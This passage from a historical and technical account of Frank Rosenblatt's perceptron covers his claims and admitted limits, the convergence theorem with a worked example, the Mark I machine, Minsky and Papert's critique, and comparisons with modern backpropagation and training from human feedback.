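At the end of the article, Rosenblatt listed possible uses for a perceptron. It might read print and handwriting, respond to spoken commands, find references for a scientist, and write abstracts. Coupled to an ordinary computer that would help with grammar and syntax, it might translate speech. In the more distant future, it might fly and land aircraft. This public list does not include handling military intelligence, a use he had proposed to CAL in April 1957.

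He then wrote that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation and that the theory was "still in its infancy". The cost of an A-unit had to fall to a few hundredths of what it would be with conventional components, and the machine still needed suitable devices for seeing and hearing. He told readers not to expect practical applications "in the immediate future" and said the next stage might take two years or ten.

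A working model of a Class C′ perceptron was due within the next year, about when the Navy had told reporters to expect its first machine. The Navy said its machine would read and write, but Rosenblatt described this model as something to study in the laboratory, starting with simple mixtures of geometrical forms. Even the laboratory model was behind the original schedule of eighteen months from the start of Navy support, which would have ended in January 1959.

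### Limits, and the question of danger

In December 1958 *The New Yorker* published a conversation with Rosenblatt, who was passing through New York on his way to see Yovits in Washington. Rosenblatt said that Yovits objected to talk of mechanical brains, but added that a self-organizing system is "precisely what any brain is". He also said that a nonbiological object would, for the first time, organize its surroundings in a meaningful way.

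But Rosenblatt also named things the perceptron could not do. Alwis quotes him as saying it could tell a dog from a cat but, by his calculations, could not yet tell whether the dog was to the left or the right of the cat. It still had to learn depth perception and "refinements of judgment". A poem by Dobson and Mosteirin includes lines from the interview, and in it he also says that love, hope and despair are beyond the machine.

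The limit about the dog and the cat is consistent with the July demonstration, in which the simulated perceptron learned left from right, because each square there had a fixed place in one half of the field or the other. Whether a dog is to the left of a cat depends on the positions of both animals, and it can be true anywhere in the field. A machine with separate responses for "dog", "cat", "left" and "right" could turn on all four and still not show which animal was on which side. Even the claim that it could tell a dog from a cat was bold, since the simulations Rosenblatt described that summer used simple geometrical forms.

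Rosenblatt did not discuss any danger from such machines in *Research Trends* or in the passages that later writers quote from the April proposal and his interviews. He and the Navy talked about machines that might think, reproduce and be conscious, but they did not ask whether people could control them. The *Globe* and the *Monitor* treated the Soviet Union as the threat and the perceptron as part of the defense against it. The headlines about Frankenstein and the replacement of human brains came closest to a warning, but with no argument about how a machine might cause harm. Rosenblatt complained in 1961 that the Frankenstein headline did nothing to "inspire scientific confidence".

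## From proposal to research program, 1958 to the 1960s

Rosenblatt spent the year after his first report working out the theory behind it. CAL issued the result in January 1958 as report VG-1196-G-1, *The Perceptron: A Theory of Statistical Separability in Cognitive Systems*. He could now calculate the probability of a correct answer, which in January 1957 he had only expected to be high. He adapted his *Psychological Review* article from this "first full report".

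### What the theory predicted

The calculation depends on how far the active A-units for two patterns overlap. Suppose that an A-unit fires for a first pattern, with e excitatory and i inhibitory connections active. When a second pattern replaces the first, some points on the retina go dark and others light up. The unit loses lₑ excitatory and lᵢ inhibitory signals and gains gₑ and gᵢ new ones. In the *Psychological Review* article, Rosenblatt gave the condition for it to fire again:

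e − i − lₑ + lᵢ + gₑ − gᵢ ≥ θ.

For example, a unit with a threshold of 2 fires when it receives three excitatory signals and one inhibitory signal. If it loses one of each, the total is still 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, and it fires. If it also gains an inhibitory signal, the total drops to 1 and it does not fire. P꜀, the measure of overlap, is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations that meet the condition, divided by Pₐ.

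Rosenblatt also calculated how the machine with 100 A-units in each source set would perform with unlimited training. After 100 squares and 100 circles, its predicted success rate was 0.92 for figures it had already seen and 0.85 for new ones. With further training, both rates approach 0.887. The rate for familiar figures falls because a machine with little training recognizes a familiar square partly by the traces that square left. After many thousands of squares, each one contributes so little to the total that having seen it before gives no advantage.

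Rosenblatt took the common limit as mathematical proof that the machine could generalize. The limit also meant that a machine of this size would get about 11 figures in 100 wrong however long it was trained, and only adding A-units would reduce the errors.

### Classes without a trainer

These predictions assume a trainer who forces the correct response. An untrained perceptron drifts toward giving one response to everything, and the small machine with eight A-units shows why. A square activates units 1 and 2 of each source set and happens to get Response 1, so a1 and a2 gain value. A circle then activates units 2 and 4 of each set. Since a2 already has some value and the other source set has none, the circle also gets Response 1, and a2 and a4 gain value. Each time Response 1 occurs, it becomes more likely to occur again, even for patterns that have little in common.

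By 1961 Rosenblatt had tested his idea that decaying values would fix this, and he no longer claimed that decay would work in any environment. *Principles of Neurodynamics* describes simulations in which a very large perceptron, without a trainer, saw horizontal and vertical bars, each 4 by 20 points. Rosenblatt used the gamma rule with decay, reinforced only one of the two responses and added a small constant loss of value.

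The machine separated the bars perfectly. Every horizontal bar crosses every vertical bar at the same number of points, so under the gamma rule, reinforcing one horizontal bar strengthens the response to the nearest horizontal bars but, on average, not to the vertical ones. The class therefore spread from neighbor to neighbor until it included all the horizontal bars, while the constant loss kept the vertical ones out. Decay sped up this process but was not necessary for it.

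The success depended on this special geometry. When Rosenblatt replaced the vertical bars with pairs of thin horizontal bars, the machine could not separate single bars from double ones by itself, though it learned the task easily with a trainer. He called the arrangement "too contrived to be biologically plausible" and concluded that simple perceptrons form classes by similarity only under very restrictive conditions.

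Rosenblatt put his hopes instead in networks with a second layer of A-units, or with connections among the A-units. Such a network could learn from the order in which patterns appear. Real objects usually stay in view for a while and move, so successive patterns are often views of the same thing. If the network strengthens connections between these patterns, it can learn which changes of position to ignore.

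Readers doubted that this process would settle when patterns arrived in random order, because a disruptive sequence was bound to turn up eventually. Rosenblatt asked the mathematician Harry Kesten for help. Kesten proved that if the patterns follow one another quickly enough, the network will very probably stay close to its predicted state. His proof opens Rosenblatt (1963), *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2*, the Cornell group's report for that year.

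### Simulations and the Mark I

CAL first tested the theory with simulations on the IBM 704. By the following summer, Rosenblatt reported that the simulations had confirmed all its main predictions. Simulation suited a statistical theory because a programmer could generate ten or twenty perceptrons with different random wiring, give them all the same task and average the results, whereas a physical machine was only one sample.

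CAL built one anyway. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a machine with 400 S-units, 512 A-units and 8 R-units. The S-units used a 20-by-20 array of light-sensitive resistors, mounted where the film would go in a modified camera. Each S-unit sent out +24 and −24 volts when lit and nothing when dark. Operators wired these outputs to the A-units through a plugboard. Each A-unit added its incoming voltages and closed a relay if the sum passed the threshold.

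The machine stored each value as the position of a potentiometer, a variable resistor like a volume knob. A small electric motor turned the shaft during reinforcement, and the output ranged from −11 to +11 volts. Because the memory was mechanical, it persisted when activity stopped, unlike a memory made of circulating impulses. But the values changed slowly. At full reinforcement voltage, the shaft turned about one-sixteenth of a revolution per minute, and erasing the values before a new experiment took more than twenty minutes.

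Switches let the operator choose among the rules Rosenblatt had analyzed. For the gamma system, an extra unit beside each R-unit kept the sum of its A-unit values near zero. For decay, a second potentiometer on each shaft drove the motor slowly back toward zero. The operator could force responses, correct mistakes, or leave the machine to form its own classes.

Rosenblatt reported that the Mark I could be taught eight block letters in varying positions. The full alphabet, with each letter in a fixed position, was about the limit of its capacity. With two typefaces at once it reached only about 85 percent accuracy, and on tasks this hard, moving a letter from its learned position was likely to destroy the correct response. The hardware had not solved the 1957 problem of recognizing a form wherever it appears. Nagy points out that commercial machines had been reading letters for several years,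 and he sees the Mark I's achievement as learning to read them from its mistakes.

Nagy also judges that most of ONR's money went into building machines, while most of the significant results came from simulations on general-purpose computers. He gives no financial accounts to support this, but he had no motive to belittle the hardware, since he designed circuits for the group's next machine. Rosenblatt wrote in 1961 that researchers could at that time learn little from physical models that they could not learn from analysis and simulation. He expected physical models to become more useful as networks grew and experimenters wanted to use real objects and sounds.

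### Correcting only the mistakes

By February 1960, Hay and colleagues were telling operators that error correction generally produced better learning than forcing. To state the rule, it helps to use the simpler perceptron that Rosenblatt analyzed in 1961, with one R-unit and values that can be positive or negative. Let aₖ be 1 if A-unit k is active and 0 if it is not, and let vₖ be its value. The total signal is

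u = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ.

The machine answers "square" if u is positive and "circle" if it is negative. Let ρ be +1 when the correct answer is "square" and −1 when it is "circle". Then the rule is:

- if ρu > 0, change nothing;
- otherwise, replace each vₖ with vₖ + ρaₖ.

Forcing makes the second change every time, whether the machine was right or wrong.

Forcing left the earlier example of two squares and a circle in a permanent tie. The table shows error correction on the same three patterns. Each value is a unit's "square" value minus its "circle" value, so four numbers replace eight. A total of zero counts as a mistake.

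| Pattern | Active units | Total | Right? | Values of units 1–4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First square | 1 and 2 | 0 | No | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Circle | 2 and 4 | 1 | No | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| Second square | 3 and 4 | −1 | No | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| First square | 1 and 2 | 1 | Yes | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Circle | 2 and 4 | 0 | No | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Second square | 3 and 4 | 0 | No | 1, −1, 2, 0 |
| First square | 1 and 2 | 0 | No | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
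| Circle | 2 and 4 | 0 | No | 2, −1, 2, −1 |

After seven corrections the totals are 1, −2 and 1, all with the correct sign, and learning stops.

The convergence theorem guarantees this if some set of values classifies all the examples correctly and every example keeps recurring. The starting values and the order of the examples do not matter.

The proof follows the sum of the squares of all the values, written |v|². Start from zero, and let M be the largest number of A-units that any one pattern activates. A correction happens only when the total is zero or has the wrong sign, so it can raise |v|² by at most M. After N corrections, |v|² is therefore no more than NM. But if a solution exists, every correction also pushes the values partly in its direction, so the corrections cannot cancel out. With n examples, |v|² must be at least αN²/n, where α is a positive number that depends on how the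 patterns overlap. Both limits can hold only if

N ≤ nM/α.

In the example, n is 3, M is 2 and α is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which allows at most ten corrections. Rosenblatt admitted that the bound is usually a poor estimate of the actual number and that his original proof was not rigorous. He credited Kesten, H. D. Block and R. D. Joseph with much of the final version.

He proved that forcing has no such guarantee. If one class appears much more often than the other, its reinforcement can outweigh that of the rarer class. He gave the example of teaching a perceptron to tell E from X when the letters appear as often as they do in English text. Larger figures can cause the same problem because they tend to activate more A-units.

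The theorem does not guarantee that a solution exists or that a trained perceptron will classify new figures correctly, both of which Rosenblatt had wanted in 1957. For any perceptron with fewer A-units than examples, some classifications are impossible. When a solution exists, the theorem guarantees only that the perceptron will eventually stop making mistakes on the examples used in training.

### Cornell and the aerial photographs

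By July 1963 Rosenblatt was directing about twenty people in the program that ONR had funded at Cornell since 1959, with additional money from the National Science Foundation. The program had moved well beyond the photoperceptron and closer to biology. Its staff worked on the mathematics of networks, computer simulation, the chemistry of nerve signals and a speech-recognition machine called Tobermory. Nagy lists 1,600 A-units in Tobermory's first association layer, 1,000 in its second and 12,000 adjustable connections to 12 R-units.

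CAL continued to work on aerial photographs. In 1960 Albert Murray, a manager who had approved the Mark I manual, wrote the first report of Project PICS, on whether perceptrons could help to interpret photographs. Dobson and Mosteirin reproduce its drawing of a design for "twin perceptrons". A year later Rosenblatt mentioned this work only as a preliminary study. He expected the perceptrons in his book to have "extremely limited capabilities for pictorial recognition", mainly of objects against simple backgrounds, which aerial photographs seldom have. In 1963 the Cornell group published a pilot study of photographs of particle tracks in a bubble chamber.

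### Criticisms and replies

In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt gave three reasons for the hostility the perceptron had met since 1957. He conceded that his early reports lacked mathematical rigor and offered the book's theorems as the remedy. He also blamed the press for its sensational coverage. Finally, he said that critics took the perceptron for an attempt at artificial intelligence, and insisted that it was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition."

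This is a fair answer to anyone who compared the Mark I with a commercial reading machine. It also means the perceptron can be judged by whether it behaves like a brain, and Rosenblatt admitted that it often did not. He wrote that connections that switch between positive and negative values were a mathematical convenience with no basis in biology. When the untrained perceptron sorted bars, it learned more and more slowly, whereas a person would speed up after grasping the difference.

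His own list of faults in three-layer perceptrons, those with one layer each of S-, A- and R-units, was harsher than most outside criticism:

| Fault | His example or explanation | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too large | To add a million digits at once, it must represent 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences; one digit at a time needs only 10⁸ states | Some savings from extra layers |
| Too slow to learn | It needs many examples of every class | Better generalization |
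| Too dependent on a trainer | Someone must already know the right answers | Extra layers that learn from moving patterns |
| Poor at generalizing | Training with circles and triangles in the upper half of the retina does not carry over to the lower half | A second layer of A-units, or connections among them |
| Poor at separating parts of a scene | A mixture of familiar figures confuses it | Possibly feedback to earlier layers; still unsolved |

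The computer scientist Marvin Minsky pressed the last point in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He argued that a system that describes a scene with a fixed list of properties is very weak when the scene contains several objects. Rosenblatt called the article an entertaining statement of the views of "the loyal opposition". He replied that a perceptron with feedback could attend to one familiar object at a time, but agreed that perceptrons still could not recognize abstract relations, such as one figure being inside another.

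Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert proved theorems supporting such doubts in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied what a perceptron can compute if each A-unit is connected to only part of the retina. They proved that to decide whether the number of lit points is odd or even (parity), a perceptron needs at least one A-unit connected to every point on the retina. A perceptron also cannot decide whether a figure is all in one piece (connectedness) if each A-unit is connected to only a small patch, however many A-units there are.

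A perceptron with A-units between the retina and the R-unit can easily tell one lit point from two. For example, two A-units can each connect to both points, the first with a threshold of 1 and a value of +1, the second with a threshold of 2 and a value of −2. One lit point activates only the first unit, giving a total of +1, while two lit points activate both, giving 1 − 2 = −1. People often summarize the book as a proof that perceptrons cannot do this task, but that is true only if the retina connects directly to the R-unit, an arrangement whose limits Rosenblatt had already pointed out.

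Rosenblatt had also proved that for any classification, some three-layer perceptron can represent it. His construction uses a separate A-unit for every possible pattern, which on the Mark I's retina would mean 2⁴⁰⁰ A-units, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He called it uneconomical and of little practical interest. His proof shows only that a solution exists, so it is compatible with Minsky and Papert's results on the resources some solutions require.

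Minsky and Papert also suspected, wrongly, that adding more trained layers would not help much. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in July 1971, before researchers had a widely used method for training multilayer networks.

### What present networks keep and replace

In 1958, a value belonged to an A-unit and affected everything the unit sent out. By 1961, Rosenblatt preferred to attach values to individual connections because this needed fewer units. Present neural networks still store what they learn as the strengths of connections and adjust those strengths by working through examples.

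The fixed random connections have mostly disappeared, and so has the restriction to one trained layer. Rosenblatt tried to remove both limits himself. This was difficult because a trainer knows what the R-units should have done but not what each A-unit should have done. His "back-propagating error correction procedure" worked backward from the R-units' mistakes. If an active A-unit had contributed to a mistake, the procedure would, with some probability, mark it as wrong and change its incoming connections.

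Rosenblatt's procedure needed an element of chance. He gave an example in which two A-units start with identical connections but must take on different roles to perform the task. A deterministic rule that uses only local information would always correct both units identically, so their roles could never differ. His procedure solved such problems in principle, but too much change in the first layer made learning unstable.

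Modern backpropagation shares part of its name and its backward direction with Rosenblatt's method. It uses calculus to calculate how a small change in each connection would affect the total error, then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce that error. This works with modern units, which respond gradually, but not with Rosenblatt's all-or-nothing units, because a small change in a connection usually leaves their output the same. Nagy finds no sign that Rosenblatt considered this approach.

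Dobson and Mosteirin think Rosenblatt's reward and punishment also survive in the training of language models from human feedback. In the usual version of this training, people compare pairs of answers from the model, and a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer. The language model is then adjusted so that it is more likely to give answers the second network scores highly. As in the perceptron, a judgment of the machine's behavior changes the strengths of its connections.

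But when a perceptron has only two possible responses, marking "square" as wrong also identifies "circle" as right, so the punishment supplies the correct answer. A language model can give an enormous number of answers, and a low score for one does not identify a good one. Error correction is more like the earlier stage of language-model training, in which the model predicts the next word of a text and the word that actually follows is the right answer.

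In 1961, Rosenblatt sketched something closer to human feedback. He imagined a perceptron that senses its own "discomfort" and makes small random changes to its connections. The changes become permanent if the discomfort falls and fade away if it doesn't. Preliminary simulations suggested that this would work reasonably well. Dobson and Mosteirin's claim fits this scheme much better than it fits forcing or error correction, but the resemblance does not show that the later method came from it. Later researchers could have taken the idea directly from psychologists, who had studied reward and punishment in animals long before the perceptron.
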